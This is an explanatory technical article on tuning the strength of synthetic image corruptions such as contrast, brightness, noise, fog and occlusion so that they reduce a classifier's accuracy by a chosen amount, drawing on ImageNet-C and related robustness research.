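# Setting the severity of synthetic image transformations so that they imitate distribution shift

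## What does it mean to imitate a distribution shift at a chosen severity?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Suppose developers train a classifier to sort photographs by the object in them, using only pictures taken in broad daylight, and someone then runs it on pictures taken at dusk. The objects and their names are the same, but the pictures are darker, with duller colours and more camera noise. The classifier will probably make more mistakes than it did in its developers' tests.

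To estimate how many more errors a classifier makes at dusk, researchers often darken labelled photographs by a fixed rule and measure its accuracy again. They have to choose how much to darken the photographs. One way is to decide in advance how much accuracy the classifier should lose, say 15 percentage points, and adjust the darkening until it loses that much. This adjustment is called calibration, a word that elsewhere in machine learning means the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The chosen drop in accuracy is called the target drop, and the classifier used to set the darkening is called the reference model.

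Noon photographs darkened enough to lower the classifier's accuracy by 15 points still differ from photographs taken at dusk. The harder part of the subject is judging how well they can substitute for dusk photographs.

### Distribution shift and covariate shift

Training images X and their correct labels Y follow a joint distribution P_train(X, Y), and the data in use follow P_test(X, Y). *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition of distribution shift, which is any difference between these two distributions. Covariate shift is the narrower case in which P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. Dusk comes close to this, because bad light changes how a dog looks but not its correct label. It may not be a pure case, because the mix of objects in front of the camera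 can also change in the evening. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call the covariate-shift assumption unverifiable and often unrealistic.

Such a shift can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier, on 10,000 daytime photographs of ten kinds of object. It correctly classified 80.39% of new daytime photographs but only 48.31% of night-time ones. *Similarity Min-Max* (2023) reports 53.32% accuracy for the same architecture on night photographs from the same dataset, and 65.87% for a method that adapts to darkness without any night-time training images, so the night photographs contained enough information to recover some of the lost accuracy.

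A change in the inputs can also leave a model's performance unharmed. *WILDS* (2020) includes a driving model trained on a roughly even mixture of daytime and non-daytime images. The model did slightly better on a test set with no daytime images than on the mixture.

Real shifts also vary in severity. Light fades continuously through twilight, and *Dark Model Adaptation* (2018) is based on the conjecture that daytime scenes differ less from twilight scenes than from night scenes. This gives some support for imitating a shift with a transformation of adjustable severity.

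### Why researchers alter images they already have

To build a test set of real dusk photographs, someone has to take or find the pictures and label them. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, describe this work as slow and labour-intensive, and Lengyel and colleagues note that nobody can collect images of every possible condition in advance. Altering a photograph that is already labelled avoids both steps, because the altered image keeps the original's label.

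Altering images also makes it easier to tell what caused a drop in performance. Lengyel and colleagues assembled their day and night photographs from three existing collections, so a night picture may differ from a day picture in its object, camera and framing as well as its light. In *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) altered driving videos in twelve ways, including fog, glare and lens occlusion, and each altered clip matches its clean original pixel for pixel in alignment. If a model handles the clean clip but fails on the altered one, the alteration is the only possible cause.

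Transformations also give control over strength, whereas a photographer cannot choose how dark it is at dusk. A transformation is a function that alters an image by a set rule. Its strength parameter is a number, such as the standard deviation of added noise, that sets how strongly it acts. Much of the literature calls transformations corruptions, after ImageNet-C, the best-known collection of them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Each corruption comes at five severity levels, which are fixed steps of strength. Most have an everyday counterpart. For example, brightness varies with daylight and Gaussian noise appears in low light, so dusk would fall under at least two of the fifteen.

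Researchers give up realism to control severity. *Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) divides existing datasets into synthetic ones, where researchers control the severity but the images or shifts are unrealistic, and real ones, where the images and shifts are realistic but researchers can't control the severity. Dünkel and colleagues argue that simple corruptions often fail to capture real-world shifts.

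### Accuracy and drop as functions of strength

Let x be an image with correct label y, let f be the model, and let T(x, s) be the image that results from applying transformation T at strength s, with T(x, 0) = x. The accuracy at strength s is

A(s) = P( f(T(x, s)) = y ).

The probability runs over images from the test distribution, and over the transformation's own randomness if it has any, as when each picture receives fresh noise. Researchers estimate it by the fraction of test images that the model gets right. The drop is

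D(s) = A(0) − A(s).

Suppose the transformation multiplies every pixel value by 1 − s. At s = 0 nothing happens. At s = 1 every image is black, a deterministic classifier gives the same answer each time, and with ten equally common classes its accuracy is exactly 10%. If it started at 80%, then D(1) is 70 points. A target drop of 15 points calls for a strength somewhere in between, at which A(s) = 65%. (Fifteen points off 80% is nearly 19% of the correct answers, so it matters whether a paper that writes of "a 15% drop" means points or a proportion.)

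Hendrycks and Dietterich define a model's corruption robustness as this probability averaged over a set of corruptions. Calibration requires the probability for a single transformation at a single strength, which is A(s).

The formula scores the model's answer on the altered image against the original image's label. This relies on the covariate-shift assumption that the correct label stays the same when the image changes. The assumption holds only while the altered image still contains what the label depends on.

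### Parameter value, image change and lost accuracy

Papers use "severity" for quantities that need not agree. It can mean the value of the strength parameter, or the severity level tied to that value. It can also mean how much the image changed, by some measure of the difference between T(x, s) and x, or the loss of performance, D(s).

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) measured both image change and classifier accuracy, so the two can be compared. They applied ten corruptions to ImageNet photographs and tested classifiers that route every prediction through a layer of named concepts. They measured image change with peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). PSNR, in decibels, reflects the average squared difference between pixels. SSIM compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. On both, a lower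 number means a bigger change. Some results follow for one of the classifiers, which had 70% accuracy on the uncorrupted photographs.

| Transformation | Severity level | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch masking | 5 | 11.8 | 0.67 | 47% | 23 points |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 13.4 | 0.17 | 5% | 65 points |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 24.7 | 0.71 | 24% | 46 points |
| Fog | 1 | 14.4 | 0.64 | 56% | 14 points |

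Three of these rows share the top severity level, yet their accuracy drops range from 23 to 65 points. PSNR does not order the drops correctly either. Patch masking, which covers 30% of the picture, changes the pixels more than the noise does but lowers accuracy about a third as much, probably because it leaves the other 70% untouched while noise affects the whole picture. JPEG compression at its highest level produces roughly a tenth of the squared pixel error of the lightest fog, but lowers accuracy by over three times as many points. SSIM does better at comparing noise with masking, but it ranks JPEG compression as the mildest of the four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that severity levels can be compared within one type of corruption, but that the same level does not mean equal difficulty across types.

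People can also misjudge how much an alteration will harm a model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a small network on handwritten digits altered in several ways. Shifting the digit sideways looked least harmful to them, but it hurt the network's performance most.

Different meanings of severity also get mixed up under a single name. Aher gives each clip a "Global Sensor Health Index", which is supposed to quantify the perceptual impact of the degradation. However, the reference values are calculated from the applied severity setting and a weight for each corruption type, without input from any viewer or model. They fall steadily from level 1 to level 5, as expected of values computed from the setting, so the fall is not evidence that the levels are well spaced for people or networks.

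### What a chosen drop is good for

One use of choosing the severity is to compare transformations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method helps more against noise or against masking. At level 5, the classifier in the table loses 65 points on noise and 23 on masking, and that gap alone could explain any difference in the benefit. If the reference model loses 20 points on both transformations, the gap is gone, at least for that model.

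Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object's class more than a change of brightness does, so they divide each model's errors on a corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network. This rescales the scores but doesn't change the images, so researchers still learn little about which model is better from a corruption so strong that nearly every model fails on it. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking can change as a shift grows, so a ranking at one arbitrary strength is weak evidence about the ranking at other strengths.

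The other main use is in testing drift detectors and monitors, which are programs that raise an alarm when a deployed model's data or performance changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should sound only for harmful shifts, those that raise the model's error by more than a preset tolerance, which they set at 5 and 10 percentage points. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, instead use a ceiling on the error rate. Their system abstains or hands over to a person when it can no longer certify an error rate of 20% or less. A tester of such systems wants some shifts just below the limit and some just above it, but preset severity levels produce these only by chance. When Podkopaev and Ramdas added three strengths of fog to small colour photographs, only the heaviest was consistently harmful, and they could learn this only by running the model.

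Many tests still define severity by corruption level. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) reports how a detector responds to each of the five levels of CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C. Corruptions at the same level can do very different amounts of harm. One of the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues ran on this set scored 95% on clean images, 93% under level 2 fog and 67% under level 2 noise. A detector that raises an alarm for that noise but not for that fog may be doing what its owner wants. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) measures harm more directly. It feeds a monitor a stream whose corruption rises from level 0 to level 5, and reports a correlation of 0.98 between the monitor's score and the model's hidden accuracy.

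The harm also has to be big enough to measure. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, uses a deliberately cautious bound. With 1,280 examples, the bound treats a drop of less than about 4.8 points as possible sampling noise, so a target drop of 3 points would need a larger test set.

Lost accuracy is the wrong measure of severity for some detectors. *Failing Loudly* (2018) describes a shift that its tests detected but that did not harm the classifier's performance. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports, from experiments on X-rays, that tracking a model's performance is a poor way to detect changes in its inputs. If a detector is meant to report any change in the inputs, a harmless shift is a fair test of it, and calibrating severity to a drop in accuracy would exclude that test.

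### What a matching drop leaves open

Very different images can produce the same drop in accuracy. In the earlier dusk example, if real dusk is found to lower the classifier's accuracy by 15 points, some degree of darkening will also lower it by 15 points. So will some amount of noise, or a grey rectangle of the right size in the middle of every picture. D(s) is the same for all three, even though the rectangle looks nothing like dusk.

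Calibration therefore raises two questions. The first is how to choose s, given a transformation, a model and a target. This is a search problem, and it involves some statistics because A(s) can only be estimated. The second is how to tell whether T(x, s) resembles a real shift or merely destroys information that the correct label depends on and that no model could recover. If the rectangle covers the dog, the classifier's error is little evidence of how accurate it would be in bad light.

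Researchers already make some of these judgements by eye or by rule. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often obscures the object. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses satellite images, adds no synthetic cloud when the task is to outline objects or regions, because in one of its datasets the target is real cloud. It calls its corruptions physically motivated and says they "approximate rather than replace" real shift.

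The day-and-night experiment is a reason to take the question of resemblance seriously. Lengyel and colleagues varied brightness, contrast and colour at random during training, and their classifier still lost 32 points at night. The variations may have been too mild, or night may differ from day in ways that turning down the brightness does not reproduce.

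## What do contrast, brightness, noise and overlay transformations change in an image?

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The formulas below divide them by 255, so 0 is black and 1 is the brightest value the file can hold. A grey pixel has the same value in all three colours. The running example is an image of four grey pixels with the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, which have a mean of 0.4.

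YAMLE, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, contains a copy of the ImageNet-C code that its developers adapted to images of different sizes. It uses these constants for severity levels 1 to 5:

| Transformation | Constant | Images of 65 pixels or more | Images of 32 pixels or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | factor c | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 |
| Brightness | added amount b | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 |
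| Gaussian noise | standard deviation σ | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |
| Shot noise | photon scale λ | 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 | 500, 250, 100, 75, 50 |
| Impulse noise | replaced fraction p | 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 |
| Frost | weight of the photograph | 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, 0.6 | 1, 1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.75 |
| Frost | weight of the frost picture | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.75 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.45 |

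For contrast and shot noise a smaller constant means a stronger effect.

### Contrast

Lowering contrast moves every pixel towards the mean of the image, m:

x′ = m + c(x − m).

At c = 1 nothing changes, and at c = 0 the whole image is one uniform colour. Level 1, the mildest setting, removes 60% of the contrast, and the four pixels become 0.28, 0.36, 0.40 and 0.56. At level 5 they become 0.385, 0.395, 0.40 and 0.42, which a file stores as 98, 101, 102 and 107. Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute everyday differences in contrast to lighting conditions and the colour of the photographed object.

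The code computes m separately for red, green and blue, so a forest scene fades towards its own average green. Kornia's *2D intensity transforms*, the manual page of an image-processing library, describes a contrast setting that instead fades the picture towards grey by blending it with its greyscale mean. The two methods differ only on coloured pixels, where the same value of c may reduce a classifier's accuracy by different amounts.

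### Brightness

ImageNet-C brightens an image by adding a constant and then clipping, which means replacing any result above 1 with 1:

x′ = min(1, x + b).

At level 3 the four pixels become 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0, with the last clipped from 1.1. At level 5 they become 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0.

For coloured pixels, the code converts red, green and blue into hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of the three colours, and adds b to the value only. Because hue and saturation stay fixed, all three colours increase by the same factor. A brown pixel of (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) with b = 0.2 becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.15), a brighter brown. Adding 0.2 to each colour would give (0.6, 0.4, 0.3), which is paler.

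The other common convention, which Kornia's colour setting follows, multiplies every value by a factor. A factor of 0.5 turns the four pixels into 0.05, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.4. This halves the differences between pixels, so darkening by multiplication also lowers contrast. Subtracting 0.1 would give 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 and leave the differences unchanged. Multiplication is closer to what happens when light fades, since every part of the scene then loses the same proportion of its light. It is only an approximation, because cameras do not store values in proportion to the light they receive.

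Brightness in ImageNet-C represents changing daylight, but the code uses only positive values of the brightness parameter b, so the transformation only brightens photographs. Researchers who want to imitate dusk have to darken the images themselves.

### Gaussian, shot and impulse noise

Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every value:

x′ = clip(x + σz),

where z is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution for each pixel and colour, and "clip" now also replaces negative results with 0. *VITA* (2022) attributes this noise to lighting conditions and the temperature of the device. Suppose the four draws are −0.5, 1.2, −1.5 and 0.8. At level 3 the pixels become 0.01, 0.52, 0.13 and 0.94. At level 5 the same draws give 0, 0.76, 0 and 1, and three of the four values have hit a limit.

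Shot noise comes from light itself. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a pixel during an exposure varies by chance. The code draws a count N from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events, with mean λx, and divides it by λ:

x′ = clip(N/λ).

The constant λ is the average number of photons that a fully bright pixel collects. At level 3, the four pixels collect 1.2, 3.6, 4.8 and 9.6 photons on average. If they actually collect 1, 5, 3 and 11, their new values are 0.08, 0.42, 0.25 and 0.92. At level 5, a fully bright pixel collects only three photons on average, so after clipping each colour can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1.

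Impulse noise replaces a fraction p of the values with 0 or 1, in equal shares, and leaves the rest unchanged. *VITA* lists errors in analogue-to-digital converters and bit errors in transmission as causes. At level 3, where p is 0.09, the chance that all four grey values stay unchanged is 0.91⁴, or about 69%. If one is replaced, the result might be 0.1, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.8. The code applies the noise separately to red, green and blue, which produces coloured specks and changes more than a fraction p of the pixels. At level 5, where p is 0.27, only 0.73³, or 39%, of pixels keep all three colour values.

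The three types of noise differ mainly in how the error depends on the original value x. Before clipping, Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation σ everywhere, while shot noise has a standard deviation of √(x/λ), which grows with brightness. At every severity level, the two standard deviations are equal at a pixel value between 0.34 and 0.43. Darker pixels change less under shot noise than under Gaussian noise, and brighter ones change more. Impulse noise leaves most values unchanged and changes a few by a very large amount.

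A real sensor produces several kinds of noise together. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore combines two of them for its satellite images:

x′ = Poisson(ηx)/η + σz.

Here η has the same role as λ, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise that the electronics add when they read out the sensor. The variance is x/η + σ², so noise from the electronics dominates in dark areas and photon noise dominates in bright ones. Higher severity levels lower η and raise σ, with values set for each type of sensor.

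### Frost, fog and covered areas

An overlay puts a second picture o over the photograph. The usual formula for a semi-transparent one is

x′ = (1 − α)x + αo,

where α runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (opaque). With α = 0.5 and a uniform frost of brightness 0.7, the four pixels become 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.75. The contrast formula is a special case of this, in which the overlay is the image's own mean colour and α = 1 − c.

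ImageNet-C's frost transformation imitates ice crystals on a lens or window. The code computes a weighted sum of the image and a random crop from a photograph of frost, but the two weights do not sum to 1. At level 3 both are 0.7, so the four pixels become 0.56, 0.70, 0.77 and 1.0 (clipped from 1.05). The transformation therefore brightens the image as well as obscuring it. Frost has no single strength parameter, so anyone who wants a setting between two levels must decide how to change the two weights together.

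Fog in the same code is a proper blend. If the brightest value in the photograph is 1, the fog formula reduces to the one above, with a randomly generated cloud pattern as the overlay and α equal to 0.60, 0.67, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.75 at the five levels. Levels 3 and 4 share an α and differ only in cloud texture. Zhang and colleagues measured almost the same change in the image at both levels, with PSNRs of 12.7 and 12.6 dB.

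Opaque overlays replace some pixels and leave the others unchanged, and their strength parameter is the fraction of the area they cover. If black dust lands on the third of the four pixels, the result is 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.8, with 25% covered. Zhang and colleagues covered 2, 5, 10, 18 and 30% of the image at their five levels, either with scattered spots that stand for dust and droplets or with one large block. The arrangement of the covered pixels also affects SSIM, the measure based on local patterns. Deleting 22% of the pixels individually at random lowered SSIM to 0.30, while the large block lowered it only to 0.67 although it covered 30%.

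Some overlays change type as the severity level rises. In the code for spatter, an extra corruption in ImageNet-C, levels 1 to 3 add translucent water drops, while levels 4 and 5 cover parts of the picture with brown mud. A classifier's accuracy across the five levels therefore doesn't show its response to a single effect getting stronger. For satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* varies cloud cover from about 20% to 100% of pixels and tunes the clouds' opacity separately for each dataset.

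### The same setting on different photographs

Brightening an image by 0.3 changes the pixel values in a dark patch from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.35, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The differences between pixels stay the same, and the image may look more like the daylight photographs a classifier learned from. The same setting changes a pale patch from 0.6, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 to 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, which leaves it nearly blank because values are capped at 1.

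The effects of the other families also depend on the image's content. A contrast factor of 0.1 leaves a sharp black-and-white sign readable but can reduce a misty landscape to two or three neighbouring grey levels. When Gaussian noise is added to a black area, clipping sets the negative values to 0, so at level 5 the area's average brightness rises from 0 to about 0.15. White areas darken by the same amount, so strong noise also lowers contrast. Fog is thicker on dark pictures because the code scales it by the image's brightest value. If that value is 0.5, α at level 1 is 0.75 instead of 0.60. A block that hides 10% of a photograph may cover the main subject, such as a dog, or only background, such as the sky.

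The drop D(s) averages over all these cases. A 15-point drop from brightening may come mostly from pale photographs, while accuracy on dark ones stays the same or improves. Two test sets with different proportions of dark and pale photographs would then need different values of b to reach the same target drop.

### Image size

The code uses gentler constants for small images. Gaussian noise at level 3 on a 32-pixel image, the size in CIFAR-10-C, has σ = 0.08, the same as level 1 on a large image. The same level therefore means less noise in CIFAR-10-C than in ImageNet-C. For 64-pixel images, the noise constants equal the 32-pixel values in the table or lie between those and the large-image values, while contrast and brightness use the large-image values.

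It makes sense to set noise differently for small and large images, because a network can reduce noise by pooling information over neighbouring pixels. An object in a 224-pixel image covers 49 times as many pixels as the same object in a 32-pixel image, and averaging over 49 pixels reduces independent noise sevenfold. Contrast and brightness transformations act on each pixel value in the same way at any resolution, so their gentler constants for small images need another explanation. Presumably small images are already hard to recognise, so the same change would do more damage.

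The effect of blurring or shrinking also depends on the size of the image. Shrinking by a fixed factor affects large images less than small ones. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) compares datasets with different image sizes, so it first resizes every image to 256 pixels on the shorter side.

### Order of operations, file format and random seeds

Most classifiers take images of one fixed size, so software resizes each photograph first. Shrinking a 224-pixel image to 32 pixels by averaging reduces added noise with σ = 0.38 to about 0.38/7 = 0.05. Noise added after the shrinking keeps its full strength. An example in the documentation of the TorchUncertainty toolkit corrupts 32-pixel CIFAR images and then enlarges them to 256 pixels, so each speck of noise becomes a blot about eight pixels wide.

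Software also normalises images, usually by subtracting a fixed mean from each colour and dividing by a fixed standard deviation, both computed on training images. For ImageNet the standard deviation is roughly 0.22, so noise with σ = 0.18 added after normalisation equals only about 0.04 on the original scale. *Beyond Accuracy* corrupts images before normalisation because a deployed system has only its training statistics, so the mismatch between them and the new images is part of the shift. Normalising each image by its own mean and standard deviation would cancel the contrast transformation, apart from rounding.

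The order of transformations also matters. At dusk, light fades before it reaches the camera's sensor, so an imitation of dusk should darken the photograph before adding noise. If the noise is added first, darkening the photograph reduces the noise too.

Saving a transformed image as a JPEG can change it further. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares these files with the same corruptions applied in memory, without saving the images first. For an Inception v3 classifier trained on noisy images, accuracy under level 5 Gaussian noise was 57% in memory and 10% on the files, though people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. An Inception v3 with ordinary training lost less accuracy. Averaged over the five levels, it scored 40.3% in memory and 36.6%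 on the files for Gaussian noise, and 40.3% and 31.1% for defocus blur.

The compressed files are harder for these networks even though they seem to contain less noise. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 should give a PSNR of about 21.9 dB, but Zhang and colleagues measured 24.5 dB on the level 1 files, which means little more than half the expected squared error. On CIFAR-10-C, which comes uncompressed, they measured 28.1 dB, close to the expected 28.0 dB. The compressed files probably contain less noise because JPEG usually stores colour at reduced resolution, which averages away much of the coloured noise. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats "in memory" and "on disk" corruptions as separate test conditions. A strength calibrated in memory may miss its target drop once the images are saved as JPEGs.

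Software packages also differ in what they accept and return. PyPI's *Access to ImageNet-C corruption functions* describes a package that expects 224-pixel images with values from 0 to 255 and a whole-number severity, so calibrating between levels requires changing the constants. The functions in the image-alteration library imgaug always round their output to whole numbers. The frost function in YAMLE's copy has constants for large images but stops with an error when it receives one. The release notes for TensorFlow's rebuilt ImageNet-C record corrections to the order of cropping and resizing and to the file encoding, so scores from before and after that release may not be comparable.

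Noise, frost crops and dust positions are random, so researchers usually fix the seed, the number from which software generates its random draws. *Beyond Accuracy* derives the seed from a base number and the image's index, so each picture gets its own noise and every method under comparison receives the same noisy picture. Seeding is easy to get wrong, as Zhang and colleagues found. Their masks would have differed between runs, even with every other random generator correctly seeded, if they had not also fixed a setting that controls how Python hashes data.

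Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on that seed. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that detect defects in factory products on images altered with noise, colour changes and random shadows. It repeated the alterations with three seeds and reported the average.

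## How is the strength that lowers performance by a target amount found?

For a target drop d, the search is for the strength s* at which

A(0) − A(s*) = d.

To estimate A(s) at one strength, researchers must alter a set of labelled images and run the reference model on all of them. A good search uses few of these runs and stops once the remaining distance from the target is smaller than the sampling error.

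### The search step by step

1. Choose a performance metric and a target drop.
2. Fix the reference model and its preprocessing, since the same strength may cost another model much less. Set aside labelled calibration images that will not appear in the test set. A strength tuned on the test images would match the target there partly by fitting their sampling error.
3. Measure A(0), then measure A(s) on a coarse grid of perhaps five to ten strengths, from almost no effect to near-guessing.
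4. Check that accuracy falls steadily along the grid.
5. Find the two neighbouring strengths whose accuracies lie on either side of the target, and narrow the gap. Bisection tests the midpoint, keeps the half that still contains the target, and repeats. Interpolation draws a straight line between the two points and reads off the strength at which the line crosses the target.
6. Apply the chosen strength to held-out images and measure the drop there.

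In *PRIME* (2021), a standard ResNet-18 scored 95.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 87.4, 81.7, 75.7, 68.3 and 56.7% on severity levels 1 to 5 of CIFAR-10-C. A 15-point drop would put accuracy at 80%, between levels 2 and 3. Linear interpolation gives 2 + (81.7 − 80)/(81.7 − 75.7), or level 2.28. These accuracies are averages over many corruptions, so an actual calibration would repeat the calculation for each corruption. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) avoid interpolation by measuring accuracy at quarter-level steps and choosing the setting nearest the target.

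The search also needs a stopping rule. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes one for a similar search, which sets a detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of human-written texts as machine-written. The algorithm moves the threshold in fixed steps, but halves the step and reverses direction whenever it overshoots. It stops when the false positive rate is within 0.05 percentage points of the target, or after 50 steps. If it has not converged by then, it uses the threshold whose false positive rate is closest to the target while still below it. An image calibration could use a similar fallback, but a tolerance of 0.05 points would usually be much finer than the sampling error in measured performance.

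Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, carried out a calibration of this kind. They wanted blur, noise and low light each to cost a model about 15 points. Their seven models answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. For each combination of model, question set and transformation, they tried the top four of eight severity levels on 200 questions and took the lowest level that cost at least 15 points. They then measured the drop Δ on the full question set and accepted the combination if

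Δ + 1.645 × SE(Δ) ≥ 0.15,

where SE is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. Of 57 combinations, 47 passed.

The check on the full set is valuable because 200 questions are too few to choose a level reliably. If about a fifth of the answers change, the standard error on 200 questions is roughly 3 points. A level that actually lowers performance by 13 points would appear to lower it by 15 or more about a quarter of the time.

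The acceptance rule is lenient, however. Its left-hand side is an upper confidence bound, so a combination fails only if the data show fairly clearly that the drop is below 15 points. A combination tested on fewer questions has a larger standard error, so it passes more easily. The rule also doesn't exclude drops that are too large, although Bhutani and colleagues flag those above 30 points. A stricter rule would require the whole confidence interval to fall inside a band, such as 13 to 17 points. More data would then make a well-matched combination easier to accept.

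### Points, clean accuracy and above-chance accuracy

"A drop of 10%" can have at least three meanings. Let g be the accuracy that a model would get by guessing. The loss can be

- in points: A(0) − A(s)
- as a fraction of clean accuracy: [A(0) − A(s)] / A(0)
- as a fraction of above-chance accuracy: [A(0) − A(s)] / [A(0) − g].

With ten equally common classes, g is 10%. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy is then 80 points above chance. Halving its above-chance accuracy removes 40 points and leaves 50%, whereas halving its clean accuracy leaves 45%. Smaller targets differ too, as this table of the accuracy left after each kind of loss shows:

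| Target | Ten classes, 90% clean | Ten classes, 60% clean | Two classes, 90% clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% of clean accuracy | 81% | 54% | 81% |
| 10% of above-chance accuracy | 82% | 55% | 86% |

Points are the easiest to explain, since each point lost is one extra mistake per hundred images. They are harder to compare across tasks, because ten points is an eighth of the above-chance accuracy in the first column but a quarter of it in the last.

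Dividing the drop in accuracy by clean accuracy adjusts for how good the model was originally. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) uses this measure, called the relative accuracy drop, for errors in a network's stored parameters. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, count a loss of more than 10% of clean accuracy as a severe failure. One of their models, Qwen3-VL-4B, has a clean accuracy of 88.4% on MMBench, a set of questions about what pictures show, so the limit is 8.8 points. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set that requires more reasoning, its clean accuracy is 31.5%, so the limit is 3.2 points.

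Dividing by above-chance accuracy makes tasks with different numbers of classes easier to compare. *Walking Noise* (2022) uses nearly the same idea for noise injected into a network's calculations. Its "midpoint noise level" is the level at which accuracy is halfway between its highest and lowest values. If the lowest value is chance, this level halves above-chance accuracy.

The guessing level g can be higher than the accuracy of random guessing. If 70% of the images show cats, a classifier that always answers "cat" is right 70% of the time. Models that read questions can also guess well from the words alone. Qwen3-VL-4B answers about 40% of the MMBench questions correctly with no image, so Saxena and colleagues divide each drop in accuracy by the difference between clean accuracy and no-image accuracy.

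Both fractions become unstable when the denominator is small. Seeing the images adds only 7.1 points to Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, so a one-point change is 14% of the benefit. Hasan and Peng (2026) had the same problem in *CrowdCC* with models that count people in photographs. The median clean error was about 8 people on one dataset and 63 on another, so an extra error of one person is an increase of 13% on the first and under 2% on the second.

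### Choosing the target

If the test concerns a particular use, the target can be the largest drop in accuracy that users would tolerate. Suppose a company sorts 10,000 photographs a day and its staff can correct at most 2,000 mistakes. Accuracy must then stay at 80% or above, so a classifier with 90% clean accuracy can lose 10 points, and one with 94% can lose 14. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the threshold for their alarms to be a fixed accuracy, a maximum drop in accuracy, or a maximum relative increase in error. If the error rate may at most double, accuracy can fall to 80% for a model that starts with 10% error, but only to 96% for one that starts with 2%.

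For an alarm set at 10 points, suitable targets might be 8 and 12 points. Targets of 9.8 and 10.2 would be useful only if the test set were large enough for the difference to be measurable.

When models are being compared, there may be no tolerated loss to set the target by, and one target is rarely enough. The changes in ranking that Dünkel and colleagues found also appeared when they applied seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast transformation. Comparing models at losses of 5, 15 and 30 points would reveal such changes. The largest target should still leave accuracy well above chance. Zhang and colleagues kept accuracy above chance at their harshest level because they wanted to find which stage of a classifier fails, and they could not have done so if every stage had fallen to chance.

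Some researchers choose a level based on how it affects several models. *SwordBench* uses level 4 of Gaussian and shot noise because that level consistently lowered accuracy across different networks. This makes the test less dependent on one network, but it also favours transformations that affect the networks similarly.

### A worked calibration with invented numbers

Suppose a ten-class classifier has 90% accuracy on 5,000 clean calibration images and the target accuracy is 80%. The researcher measures accuracy at a coarse grid of strengths for one transformation from each of four families. All the numbers in this example are invented.

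| Transformation | Strength parameter s | Accuracy on either side of the target | Interpolated s | Slope (points per 0.01 of s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | share of contrast removed, 1 − c | 85% at 0.70, 77% at 0.80 | 0.763 | 0.8 |
| Darkening | share of brightness removed | 84% at 0.80, 68% at 0.90 | 0.825 | 1.6 |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation σ | 84% at 0.10, 78% at 0.15 | 0.133 | 1.2 |
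| Opaque block | share of the image covered | 83% at 0.20, 78% at 0.30 | 0.260 | 0.5 |

For contrast, the target is five-eighths of the way from 85% down to 77%, so s is 0.70 + ⅝ × 0.10, or about 0.763, which corresponds to a contrast factor c of 0.237.

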